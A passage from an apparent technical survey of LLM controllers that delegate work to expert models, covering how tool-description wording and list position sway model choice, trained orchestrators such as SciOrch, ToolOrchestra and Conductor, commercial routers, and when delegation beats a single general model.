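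Models differ in which list position they favour. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models chose it 80% to 97% of the time. Moving an expert model to the top of the list would therefore make some controllers more likely to choose it and others less likely.

### When wording lowers accuracy

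In Faghih and colleagues' tests, the share of requests handled correctly stayed near 80% for GPT-4.1 and 75% for Qwen2.5-7B, whatever the edit. It could hardly have done otherwise, because both copies were the same tool. Suppose a more flattering description moves a share $\Delta p$ of requests from tool A to tool B, and the tools succeed at rates $q_A$ and $q_B$. Overall accuracy then changes by

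$$\Delta p\,(q_B - q_A).$$

Expert models usually differ in accuracy, so shifting requests between them changes the average score, whereas shifting requests between identical tools does not. In the Lancaster measurements, the two main question-answering models scored 52.6% and 40.6%. If the wording of their descriptions moved 40% of requests from the better model to the worse one, the average score would fall by almost five points.

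Wang had two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose one of two tools for each request. When both tools could do the job, adding four kinds of praise to one tool's description raised the share of requests for which the models chose it by about 43 percentage points. Adding a specification that someone could check, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, had about the same effect as adding a single superlative.

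In other trials, the praised tool could not do the job. Neither model ever chose it when it did not cover the required language or region. When its numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and the rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 0% to 21%.

Errors were most common when the limits were harder to compare. When a request involved a 300 MB file and the tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, GPT-5.4-nano chose the wrong tool 50% of the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. When the task was to email 120 people and the tools had limits of 3 and 500 recipients, its error rate was 0% without praise and 20% with it.

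Expert models have both kinds of limit. On this evidence, a controller should rarely send English text to a model clearly described as German. It is more likely to miss that a speech model accepts only short recordings, especially if the description begins with praise. Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing them. The results also cover two small models, so stronger controllers may make fewer of these mistakes.

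### Better search

*Gorilla* (2023) describes how language models of the time often invented incorrect calls to software, including the calls that load models from Hugging Face and two similar hubs. Such a call includes the model's name, so an invented one can point to a model that doesn't exist. The paper's model, also called Gorilla, was a version of LLaMA trained further on these calls, and it wrote them more accurately than GPT-4. When a search component supplied current documentation, it could also adapt to changes made after its training.

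HuggingGPT reduces the risk of invented model names by listing real candidates in the prompt. Retrieval replaces the language model's outdated memory with the developer's current text. Neither approach corrects a wrong description, so retrieval is an improvement only if the developer's text is accurate.

Later search systems first turn free text into structured information. PTMPicker uses a language model to extract metadata from model cards, then matches it against a structured request. HugSelect groups models by input and output type, 52 kinds of task and 87 model families, and scores them on criteria the user chooses. Either system could find a suitable model that a download ranking would miss.

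Model-search systems still depend on model cards. Joonbakhsh and colleagues removed entries with incomplete metadata, which can exclude a good model with a neglected page before the search begins. PTMPicker's evaluation was limited to 5,069 models with at least 2,000 downloads in the previous month, and its search requests were generated from information in the cards. This tests whether the system can match a request to a card, which is easier than finding the model that works best.

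### Rewriting the descriptions

A language model could rewrite developers' poor descriptions, which are common. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol and found that 3,449 described an input incorrectly and 3,093 did not describe what the tool returns. When five servers did the same job, the one whose description met the researchers' standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if all five were chosen equally often. This benefits the server's developer, but users gain nothing from it when all five work equally well.

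In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured whether rewriting tool descriptions helps users. In one example, a tool finds the year a scientific work was published. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent enters the name of the law, and the call fails. Once the description specifies that the tool needs the full title, the agent enters the title of Newton's book.

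Trace-Free+ is a small language model trained to rewrite tool descriptions. Early training examples include records of successful and failed calls along with the original description. These records gradually become rarer, until the model works mostly from the description and the list of inputs alone. It can then rewrite the description of a tool that nobody has tried.

With GPT-4.1 choosing the tools, these were the shares of requests for which every step succeeded:

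| Descriptions | Requests with several steps | Requests with one step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Rewritten by a prompted model, using general guidelines | 41.5% | 61.6% |
| Rewritten by Trace-Free+ | 44.6% | 60.7% |

Most of the gain came from rewriting the descriptions with general guidelines, which added eight points on multi-step requests. The special training added three more. On single-step requests, the guidelines did slightly better than the special training. The tests ran the correct tool at every step even if GPT-4.1 had chosen another, so one mistake could not affect the next step. Real success rates would probably be lower.

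Rewriting the descriptions helped more when there were many tools to choose from. Guo and colleagues added up to 150 irrelevant or loosely related tools and, this time, executed the agent's own choices. The success rate averaged 61% higher, in relative terms, with rewritten descriptions than with the originals. Strong models gained much less on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro improved by about 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 2.4.

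A rewriter can clarify a tool's description and infer some of the missing information. For a tool that takes a latitude, Trace-Free+ correctly added that the value must be between −90 and 90. But a rewriter can also invent limits that the tool doesn't have, and Guo and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

The problem is harder for expert models because nobody can infer from a list of inputs that an object detector misses small trucks, or that one detector is more accurate than another. Fluently rewriting a model card that contains little information could even do harm by making guesses look like documentation.

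### Fields in place of prose

Structured fields leave less room for salesmanship. Wang presented the same numeric limits either in a sentence or as a labelled field, with and without praise beside them. This is how often GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool that could do the job:

| Format | Without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Fields | 88% | 75% |

Replacing prose descriptions that contained praise with fields that contained none raised correct choices from 49% to 88%. The fields helped mainly by reducing the influence of the praise, since the model could compare limits well in prose without praise. For GPT-5.4-mini, changing the format made no clear difference, and only removing the praise helped.

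Other fixes were less reliable. Labelling a listing as sponsored reduced the effect of sales language in four of five models, but a warning in the prompt helped only one. Wang recommends that directory operators show limits as fields, hide sales text from agents and shuffle the order of listings. HuggingGPT's builders could do the last two themselves with a few lines of code.

*BiasBusters* proposes removing irrelevant tools, then choosing at random among the rest. This is fair to developers and works well if the remaining tools are interchangeable. If the expert models differ in quality, the user gets an average model when a better one was available.

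Hugging Face already has fields for a model's task, language, licence and test results, but the developer fills them in, so they can be as wrong as a written description. Wang did not test any way of verifying them.

### Results from someone other than the developer

Faghih and colleagues argue that making language models less sensitive to wording can help only to a limited extent, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what the tool does. They propose giving the model records of each tool's past performance, collected from many agents by a trusted third party or a shared protocol. The DecisionBench results are consistent with this, since controllers chose the best model more often when given measured success rates. A later section covers controllers that learn from such outcomes themselves.

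These records would have to track each tool's success rate. A count of total uses would be another popularity ranking, and a tool chosen often early on because of a flattering description or a good place in the list would keep its lead.

Estimating success rates reliably also takes a lot of data. A standard test needs about 390 requests per model to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing 55% from 50% takes nearly 1,600 requests per model. Most models on the Hub have too few downloads for anyone to learn much about them from usage records.

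Someone could test the less popular models deliberately, as the Lancaster group did with 26 vision models. The results would be most useful for tasks that resemble the test. A sentiment model's score on product reviews is useful, but the Reddit results show that it may be a poor predictor of how well the model handles political arguments.

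## Can a controller be trained to delegate well?

Training a controller on the results of its delegations improves it. In the clearest comparison, a small controller trained this way answered more questions correctly than the same model with only a prompt, at a third of the cost. It beat the best single model by only about two points. Researchers have trained such controllers almost entirely on tasks with known correct answers, so their skill on other tasks is uncertain.

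Success rates and rewritten descriptions give the controller better information but don't change the controller. Training updates the parameters of the controller, a language model, according to whether its delegations led to a correct answer. M3 also learned from outcomes, but it only chose models for plans that another program had written. A trained controller can learn what to ask, which model to ask and when to stop.

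The experts have also changed since HuggingGPT, which used mostly image, speech and small language models. Most of the systems below call general language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have different strengths but could each attempt the whole question.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The controller makes several attempts at the same question, and a program scores each one. If attempt $i$ scores $r_i$, its advantage is

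$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a controller tries four times to count the aeroplanes in a photograph, asking a different model each time, and only the second attempt gives the right number. The scores are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The second attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and the others have about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of what the controller wrote in the second attempt, including the model's name and the wording of the instruction.

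If three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of 0.58 and the failure would have −1.73. The rarer result always has the advantage furthest from zero. If all four succeed or all four fail, every score equals the average, so the controller learns nothing from the question.

A limit keeps each update small. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of an attempt's new probability to its old one. Training maximises the average of

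$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between the two bounds. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there is no further benefit in making a good attempt more than 20% likelier than before, so one lucky success can't change the controller much at once.

However, if the score depends only on the final answer, a controller that calls the wrong model and gets the right answer by luck scores as well as one that chose sensibly. This should mostly average out over many questions, but it is a weakness when the training set is small or the answers are multiple-choice.

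### SciOrch

*SciOrch* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller to answer multiple-choice science questions that come with figures. The controller is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model that can read images, and it can call 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At each of up to eight steps, it either sends one sub-question to one model or submits a final answer.

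One question is why peptides made of the same building blocks in a different order are hard to tell apart, and how a system called RefineNovo deals with this. The controller called Gemini 2.5 Pro to read the diagram of RefineNovo and GPT-5.4 to explain only the difficulty. Together, the two replies pointed to the correct option. The controller also called Claude Sonnet 4 to compare the ten options, but the software had not passed them on, so the call produced only a reply that they were missing.

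The controller's prompt sorts the 16 models into groups, such as vision models and lightweight models, and includes advice on which group suits which kind of sub-question. Training therefore supplements this written guidance.

#### Training on a tree of choices

The researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it to imitate good examples. Each delegation during training requires a paid call to a commercial model. To save money, they had the controller explore a tree of choices, in which branches share the calls made before they split. At each point in the tree, the controller proposes eight actions, and the two that differ most become branches. The program then adds branches where the results vary most, until the tree has 64 end points.

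Each action is scored against the average for all actions that start from the same point. Suppose asking Gemini leads to a correct answer on 75% of the paths that follow, and submitting immediately does so on 25%. The average is 50%, so asking Gemini gets +0.25 and submitting gets −0.25. Each decision therefore gets its own score, whereas ordinary GRPO would give every step of an attempt the same score. The update uses an algorithm called REINFORCE++, which has the same kind of limit as GRPO.

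Training rewards the controller only for accuracy. An early trial with a penalty for cost produced no meaningful savings. The full training run used 176 questions, 27 hours of processor time and $254 of calls to the commercial models.

#### Nine more correct answers

The table compares SciOrch with other methods on 240 test questions from the same two sources as the training questions. The numbers of correct answers are calculated from the published percentages.

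| Method | Correct | Accuracy | Cost of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2L, a router | 101 | 42.1% | $5.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 122 | 50.8% | $4.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 127 | 52.9% | $5.97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, majority vote over several answers | 128 | 53.3% | $14.36 |
| SciOrch | 136 | 56.7% | $10.42 |

SciOrch got nine more questions right than Gemini, the best single model. Over five runs it averaged 55.2%, about five more questions than Gemini, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The paper concludes that SciOrch beats the best single model at lower cost, but its calls cost 75% more than Gemini's. SciOrch was cheaper only than the methods that query a commercial model repeatedly.

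A much simpler rule would have done nearly as well. Gemini was the best single model on questions from one source, and GPT-5.4 was the best on questions from the other. Sending each set to its best model would have answered 131 questions correctly, or 54.6%, with one call per question. Choosing that rule required seeing the results first, but its score suggests that a coarse choice of model gives most of the benefit.

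The test also favours SciOrch slightly. For one of the two sources, the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five leading models could answer, and all five are among SciOrch's experts. On the unfiltered source, SciOrch answered 72 questions correctly and Gemini 68.

The comparison with the router is weaker than it looks. P2L was trained on people's preferences between answers, not on correct answers to science questions. It also reads only text, so it received the words in each figure but not the picture. Always choosing Gemini would have easily beaten P2L. A fairer comparison would use a router that can process images and was trained on the same 176 questions.

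Before training, the controller scored 40.0%, well below Gemini working alone, so delegation at first made the answers worse. The first of 12 rounds of training raised the controller's score to 45.2%.

Guo and colleagues argue that there is room for much more improvement, because for 89% of the questions from their main source, at least one of the models they tried was right. Much of that could be luck, since 16 models guessing at random on a question with ten options would produce at least one right answer 81% of the time.

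#### Which models it came to call

Gemini 3 Pro received 31.5% of the delegations and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.1%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 12.3% and GPT-4o with 11.6%. GPT-5.4 received only 6.1%, although it was the best single model on one of the two sources.

The choices varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 58.2% of the calls in astronomy, and GPT-4o 45.5% in physics. In six of nine subjects, the most-called model was also the most accurate on whole questions. Guo and colleagues attribute the other three to how the controller splits questions, since the best model for reading a figure may not be the best at answering the whole question. That is plausible, but the samples are too small to confirm it. Physics had 17 training questions and 15 test questions, so the preference for GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5.4, may come from a few lucky results.

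### Rewards that include cost

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia controller that learns to limit spending as well as answer correctly. The controller is built on Qwen3-8B and can call web search, a code interpreter, specialised mathematics and coding models, and general models including GPT-5. It takes up to 50 turns and sees each result before choosing the next step.

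A failed attempt earns nothing. A successful one earns

$$R = \sum_k P_k\,\tilde M_k,$$

where the measurements $\tilde M_k$ cover accuracy, cost, time and the number of calls to each tool. The program scales each measurement from 0 to 1 within the group, with the cheapest and fastest attempts at 1. The weights $P_k$ express what the user wants. An employee with confidential files, for example, could give a high weight to models that run on the company's own machines.

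Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, cost has a weight of 0.5 and everything else has a weight of zero. Two attempts succeed, at 10 and 30 cents, and two fail, at 10 and 50 cents. On the cost scale, 10 cents counts as 1 and 30 cents as 0.5, so the successful attempts earn 1.5 and 1.25. Both failures earn zero regardless of cost, so the controller gets no reward for saving money on a failed attempt.

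Su and colleagues tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects), FRAMES (questions that require several Wikipedia articles) and τ²-Bench (customer-service jobs). Costs are per question, averaged over the first two:

| Controller | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, search and code only | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2¢ |
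| GPT-5, with other models to call | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, same models, untrained | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, same models, trained | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2¢ |

The last two rows are the best evidence that training works, because the base model and the tools are the same. Accuracy rose by six to eight points and cost fell by two-thirds. The trained controller leads GPT-5 using ordinary tools by only 2.0 to 2.5 points, but the cost saving is just as large.

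GPT-5 did much worse when it could delegate. In a trial on 300 questions, it sent 98% of its calls to itself or to the smaller GPT-5-mini, even though its instructions were to get the best results at the lowest cost. Untrained Qwen3-8B sent 73% of its calls to GPT-5. After training, its calls to GPT-5 fell from 6.0 to 1.6 per task.

The trained controller rarely called the specialists. It made about 0.3 calls per task to the mathematics and coding models in total, compared with 4.6 to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the general model Qwen3-32B. The specialists were older models, so the controller might call newer ones more often. Still, the result fits poorly with the design's original premise that expert models do particular jobs better.

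#### Conductor

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller with 7 billion parameters, built at the Japanese company Sakana AI. It writes a whole plan in advance, much as HuggingGPT's controller does. The plan has up to five steps, each with an instruction, a chosen model and a list of the earlier results that the model may see. The training reward does not include cost. An unreadable plan scores 0, a readable plan with a wrong final answer scores 0.5, and a correct answer scores 1.

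Conductor averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of its seven experts. It learned to use about two steps for simple factual questions and three or four for programming problems, although the reward did not penalise extra steps. It rarely called the cheaper open models, as one would expect when the reward ignores price.

According to the paper, every rival except one router was more expensive than Conductor, but the published costs show that MasRouter was also cheaper. It averaged 1.3 cents per question, compared with 2.4 cents for Conductor. Conductor used fewer tokens, but they came from more expensive models. It was also more accurate, at 72.4% compared with 56.9%.

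Delegating well takes more than choosing the right models. A version with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same experts in the same proportions as the larger version, but it scored lower. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger version giving the experts better instructions.

Conductor's performance also depended on the worked examples in its prompt. It scored 64.3% on programming problems when the examples came from unrelated subjects, but 58.3% when they came from the subjects it was training on, perhaps because it copied familiar plans instead of looking for better ones.

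#### The 2026 successors

Sakana AI turned this research into a commercial product with two versions. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the faster version, Fugu, picks one model per input and starts with supervised training. The company ran every expert several times on questions with known answers, then converted each expert's average score $\bar r_j$ into a target probability:

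$$p(j) = \frac{e^{\bar r_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar r_k/\tau}}.$$

If three experts average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, the targets are about 73%, 27% and 0.1%. The controller therefore learns that the second expert is nearly as good as the first, which it could not learn from a single "correct" label. A second stage tests random variations of the controller on complete programming jobs and blends the most successful ones.

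Fugu-Ultra, the slower version, uses GRPO with Conductor's reward, so its training doesn't account for cost either. It scored 73.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, its best expert. Fugu scored 59.0%, so always choosing Claude might have been better. Neither comparison is fully reliable, because the experts' scores generally come from their own developers, who may have used different test software.

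Other groups do count cost. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards performance, low cost and complete, executable plans, and trains only the controller, not the experts. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) includes a reward for efficiency in training ParaManager, a 4-billion-parameter controller. Before training, ParaManager sent most of its calls to one of three models. Afterwards it split them almost evenly (34.2%, 33.1% and 32.6%). The paper presents this as a sign that the models complement one another, but choosing at random would give about the same split.

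### How much of the gain comes from expertise?

A team of models gets more attempts at a question than a single model, and extra attempts help even when all the models are the same. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) provides a useful check on this effect because its controller directs copies of one model. The controller has no special training and never tries to solve the problem. It can ask one copy for a new solution using a particular approach, ask another to combine several solutions, or propose an answer for a third to attack.

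They tested three models on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, three times each. The methods in the last three rows had roughly equal budgets:

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 42.7% | 45.3% | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Majority vote | 44.7% | 49.3% | 65.3% | 53.1% |
| Several answers, then one call to combine them | 60.7% | 52.7% | 69.3% | 60.9% |
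| ODSA | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% | 62.0% |

ODSA gained 12 points on average with no difference in expertise. But the fixed recipe of collecting several answers and combining them, without a controller, gained 10.9. The controller's decisions therefore added about one point, or roughly half a question per run, too little to distinguish from chance. Across these questions and a set of programming problems, ODSA gained 9.0 points and the fixed recipe gained 7.4. ODSA cost 9 to 22 times as much as one call.

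Telling each copy which approach to take had no consistent benefit. Without those instructions, accuracy rose by 7.3 points for GPT-OSS, fell by 3.3 for DeepSeek and stayed the same for Gemma. ODSA was good at recognising correct answers. When at least one copy had found the right answer, ODSA returned it about 81% of the time, more often than any other method tested.

Comparisons between a team and a single call therefore tend to overstate the benefit of expertise. In one of Conductor's tests, which limited each call to 4,096 output tokens, Conductor scored 72.4% and the best single expert, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 64.1%. With five times as many tokens, Gemini reached 67.6%, closing more than 40% of the gap without any delegation.

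SciOrch's results, however, are some evidence that differences in expertise matter, since a majority vote over several Gemini answers gained only 0.4 points and cost more than SciOrch did. But voting was the weakest of the three multi-call methods in ODSA's test, and Guo and colleagues did not try combining Gemini's answers. A better test would train SciOrch's controller twice, once with 16 different models and once with 16 copies of Gemini 3 Pro. Until someone does this, a fair guess is that differences in expertise account for a few points at most in these question-answering tests. Their contribution could be much larger when the experts do different things, such as reading text aloud and drawing pictures.

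### Automatic choice in products

Hugging Face added automatic model choice to its chat service, HuggingChat, in 2025, and several companies offered routers in 2026. Most of these products choose one model for the whole request.

Microsoft's router chooses among 28 models for each prompt. According to Microsoft (2026), it accepts images but chooses the model based only on the text. The question "How many aeroplanes are there?" would therefore go to the same model whether the photograph was sharp or blurred. A very long prompt may also fail if the router chooses a model that cannot accept a prompt of that length.

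A simple router may do little better than chance. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared two of its own routers with a control that used the same mix of cheap and expensive models but shuffled the questions among them. At savings of about 58%, the router based on the meaning of the request got 82 of 90 exact answers right, and the one based on rules about complexity got 71. Only the first did significantly better than the shuffled control. A company would miss this difference if it compared a router's cost and quality only with those of its most expensive model.

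Routers also get poor feedback once they are in use. A wrong choice produces no error message, only a slightly worse reply. tianpan.co's *Your Model Router Is a Load Balancer That Cannot See the Load* (2026) points out that users eventually report a spam filter's mistakes, but nothing shows whether the model a router didn't choose would have been good enough. To find out, the company would have to run both models on the same request and compare the answers.

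The problem is worst for requests without a checkable answer, such as a letter of advice. Suppose a cheap and an expensive model do equally well on the mathematics and programming questions in a router's tests, but the expensive one gives much better advice. The tests would show a difference in price but none in quality. A router that weighs price against quality would then choose the cheap model for everything, and the company would measure a saving with no loss of quality.

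### New models, changed models and missing scores

A trained controller has never used an expert released after its training. Su and colleagues tested this situation by replacing the models in their pool with ones the controller had never called. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0%, partly because the new pool did not include GPT-5. With the same pool, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 12.6%, and the best of the other prompted controllers scored 17.8%. The trained controller therefore kept much of its skill, probably because training had varied the available tools and their prices.

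The controller still needed descriptions of the new models. Su and colleagues produced these by running each model on ten tasks and having a language model summarise how it did. The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, mentions strong mathematics and mistakes with exact chemical names. Such descriptions are far more useful than most model cards, but with only ten tasks, a model that succeeds at seven could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 40% to 90%.

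Removing a model is easier than adding one. Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, promises a pool of "entirely swappable agents" and says the company can add new models as they appear. But the faster version of Fugu has one output for each expert, trained on that expert's measured results. If a customer excludes a model, the software can ignore the corresponding output. A new model has no trained output, so adding it presumably means running it on the training questions and updating the controller.

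Experts can also change after a controller has learned which ones to choose. Before the launch, Sakana AI published a table on another page titled *Sakana Fugu*, in which Gemini 3.1 came last of three experts on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the later technical report, Gemini 3.1 came first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The newer Claude and GPT models scored lower than their predecessors, so the test conditions must have changed too. A change in either the experts or the conditions could make a learned preference wrong.

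Retraining is affordable if SciOrch's $254 is typical of small systems. Finding suitable training tasks is harder. GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt fails, so researchers tend to remove tasks that current models cannot solve. Su and colleagues dropped any synthetic task that language models failed eight times in a row. The controller then gets little practice with the hardest requests, including those where it should report that none of its experts can do the job.

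Many requests have no correct answer to compare the output with. For the picture of a girl reading in the same pose as the boy, a program could check the pose but not whether the picture is any good. A language model could judge that cheaply, and GRPO would work with its scores. The controller would then learn to choose whichever image generator the judge scores highest, even if users prefer another.

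## When does delegating beat using one general model?

Delegating works better when an expert model is clearly better than the generalist, or can do something the generalist can't, and the controller chooses that expert reliably enough. In 2023 this covered almost any task involving images, because the controller could not process them. The best generalists of 2026 beat purpose-built models at finding and outlining objects in photographs, but they are still well behind at exact measurement, at restoring damaged images faithfully, and on specialised images such as microscope slides.

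### The break-even point

Suppose the right expert succeeds with probability $e$, a wrong one with probability $w$, and the generalist with probability $g$. If the controller chooses the right expert with probability $q$, delegation succeeds with probability $qe + (1-q)w$. As long as $e$ is greater than $w$, this beats the generalist when

$$q > \frac{g-w}{e-w}.$$

Take $e = 0.53$, which is close to BLIP's score on visual questions in the Lancaster measurements, and $w = 0.06$ for a model of entirely the wrong kind. If the generalist succeeds 40% of the time (an assumed figure), the controller has to choose rightly more than 0.34/0.47 of the time, or about 72%. The answer changes quickly with the quality of the generalist:

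| Generalist's success rate | Right choices needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 53% or more | Delegation cannot win |

Each point the generalist gains raises the requirement by about two points. A controller that was worth having with last year's generalist may therefore be a waste of money with this year's, even if the controller and its experts perform as well as before.

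The result also depends on how much worse the wrong expert is. The Lancaster controller always chose ViLT, which scored about 0.41, over the better BLIP model. With $w = 0.41$, delegation would beat a 40% generalist even if the controller never found the best expert. Confusing two decent models does little harm, but sending a photograph to a model for reading documents does a lot. If all the experts are strong general models, $e$ is close to $g$ and delegation can gain little, which fits SciOrch's lead of only a few points over the best single model.

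For a system like HuggingGPT, $q$ also has to cover the plan, because choosing the right expert for the wrong task doesn't help. GPT-3.5's share of rational model choices, 84%, is above 72%. But if planning and selection errors are independent, its plan and its choices were both rational on only about 66% of requests. Delegation would then succeed on 37% of requests, slightly less often than the generalist. These figures come from different tests, so they only illustrate how planning errors can make delegation worse than using the generalist, even when the controller chooses models well.

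The success rates should also describe the final reply, not the expert's raw output. If the controller spoils one in ten correct results when it writes the reply, the requirement in the example rises from 72% to 82%.

#### Adding cost and delay

Let $\Delta$ be the extra fees and waiting time that delegation causes, priced in money and divided by the value of a right answer. The condition becomes

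$$q > \frac{g-w+\Delta}{e-w}.$$

Suppose a right answer is worth 20 cents, and delegation adds half a cent in fees and five seconds of waiting, valued at a tenth of a cent per second. The total is one cent, so $\Delta$ is 0.05 and the controller now has to choose correctly 83% of the time.

Delegation can also be cheaper, since a small expert often costs far less to run than a large generalist. If delegating saved one cent in the same example, 62% would be enough. The savings disappear if the controller plans unnecessary tasks. In the Lancaster tests, such tasks raised the energy used per question almost fivefold.

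### What experts can add

If the generalist cannot produce the required output, as when Gemini 3 Pro is asked for speech, $g$ is zero and any expert that sometimes works is an improvement.

Tests of "general" models sometimes depend on delegation. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading general models with purpose-built vision models. For image generation, it paired OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a separate image model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, and did the same for three other systems. The language model wrote the instructions and the image model drew the picture. This is the HuggingGPT design without the selection step. Because there is only one expert to call, $q$ is 1 and the controller only has to write good instructions.

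Builders can also replace one expert without retraining everything else. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Multimodal Large Language Model Orchestration*, built an assistant for speech, pictures and video from existing models. Its controller issues short commands such as "need vision", and a fixed table links each command to an expert. The builders can install a better speech recogniser by changing the table. In a single model trained jointly on text, images and sound, the same upgrade might need further training to keep the parts working together. Builders should still retest the whole system after a swap, because a better detector can make the next model's answers worse, as in the surfer example.

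### General models against vision specialists in 2025

The remaining argument for experts is accuracy on narrow tasks, which researchers can measure directly. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) gave general models the standard tests for specialised vision models. Most of the general models could only write text, but the tests call for boxes, outlines and depth maps.

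They therefore split each test into questions that a model could answer in words. For example, to locate a sheep, the software divided the picture into a grid of nine crops and asked the model whether each contained part of the sheep. It discarded the empty crops and repeated the process on what was left. GPT-4o scored 60.6 on object detection this way, compared with 17.7 when it gave the coordinates directly.

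The method itself could also lower a score, so they applied the same restrictions to the specialists. The table gives GPT-4o's results beside those of a leading specialist for each task:

| Task | GPT-4o | Specialist | Specialist with the same restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the main subject | 77.2 | 90.9 | Not tested |
| Object detection | 60.6 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Labelling every pixel | 44.9 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
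| Finding the rest of an object from one point | 59.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| Estimating depth | 46.1 | 79.5 | 57.6 |

GPT-4o and the other general models lost to the specialists in every comparison. On detection, the method explains almost none of the gap. On depth, it explains about two-thirds, since the restrictions alone lowered the specialist's score by 22 of the 33 points that separated it from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's depth estimates were still poor. It scored 37.5 when given a blank picture, and the actual photograph raised that score by fewer than nine points.

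HuggingGPT used a detector from the DETR family to find objects in the airport photograph. DETR scored 73.3 on detection, so in 2025 a system that sent photographs to a DETR model would have found objects more accurately than GPT-4o alone.

### What gets lost between models

A general model that accepts images and audio can answer a question about an image from the image itself, while a text-only controller has to rely on the expert models' text output. These tests don't measure that advantage.

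In HuggingGPT's airport example, the caption mentioned only a jetliner on the tarmac, but the detector also found two trucks. Suppose the user asks how many trucks there are, and the controller has only the caption. If zero, one, two and three trucks are equally likely given the caption, the controller's best guess is right 25% of the time, even if the best language model of 2026 replaces GPT-3.5.

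Information theory has a general rule for this, the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Let $X$ be the picture, $C$ the caption and $A$ the answer. If the answer depends on the picture only through the caption, so that $X \to C \to A$, then

$$I(X;A) \le I(X;C),$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the caption reduces uncertainty about the picture. The same holds for any particular fact about the picture. In the example, the number of trucks carries two bits of uncertainty, the caption removes none of it, and so no later step can.

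*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the inequality to test how well general models see without help from image-processing software. Each model may look at the picture, but it has to draw its result with a program that can't access the picture. Anything in the drawing that depends on the picture must have come through the model's own vision.

An expert is less likely to leave out a needed detail if it receives the question. A visual question-answering model, for example, takes both the question and the photograph, so it can look for the relevant detail, such as a truck. Running several experts on one picture, as HuggingGPT tends to do, can also recover some of the missing detail, but a controller that accepts images needs those experts much less.

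Storing results can make the loss permanent. To save calls, the assistant built by Xie and colleagues stores each description and by default reuses it whenever the user returns to the same picture. If the first question was about the aeroplane and the description left out the trucks, the controller gets the same description when the user later asks about the trucks. Speech can lose information too, because their assistant transcribes it before the controller receives it. If someone says "fine" angrily, the controller gets only the word.

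The inequality applies to generalists as well. A general model turns the picture into numbers, and its answer can't contain more information about the picture than those numbers do. They usually hold far more than a one-line caption, but some detail is still lost at some stage. Tang and colleagues found that all ten models they tested scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher on a picture's rough features than on its exact pixels in the same tasks. The test can't separate failures of vision from failures of memory or programming.

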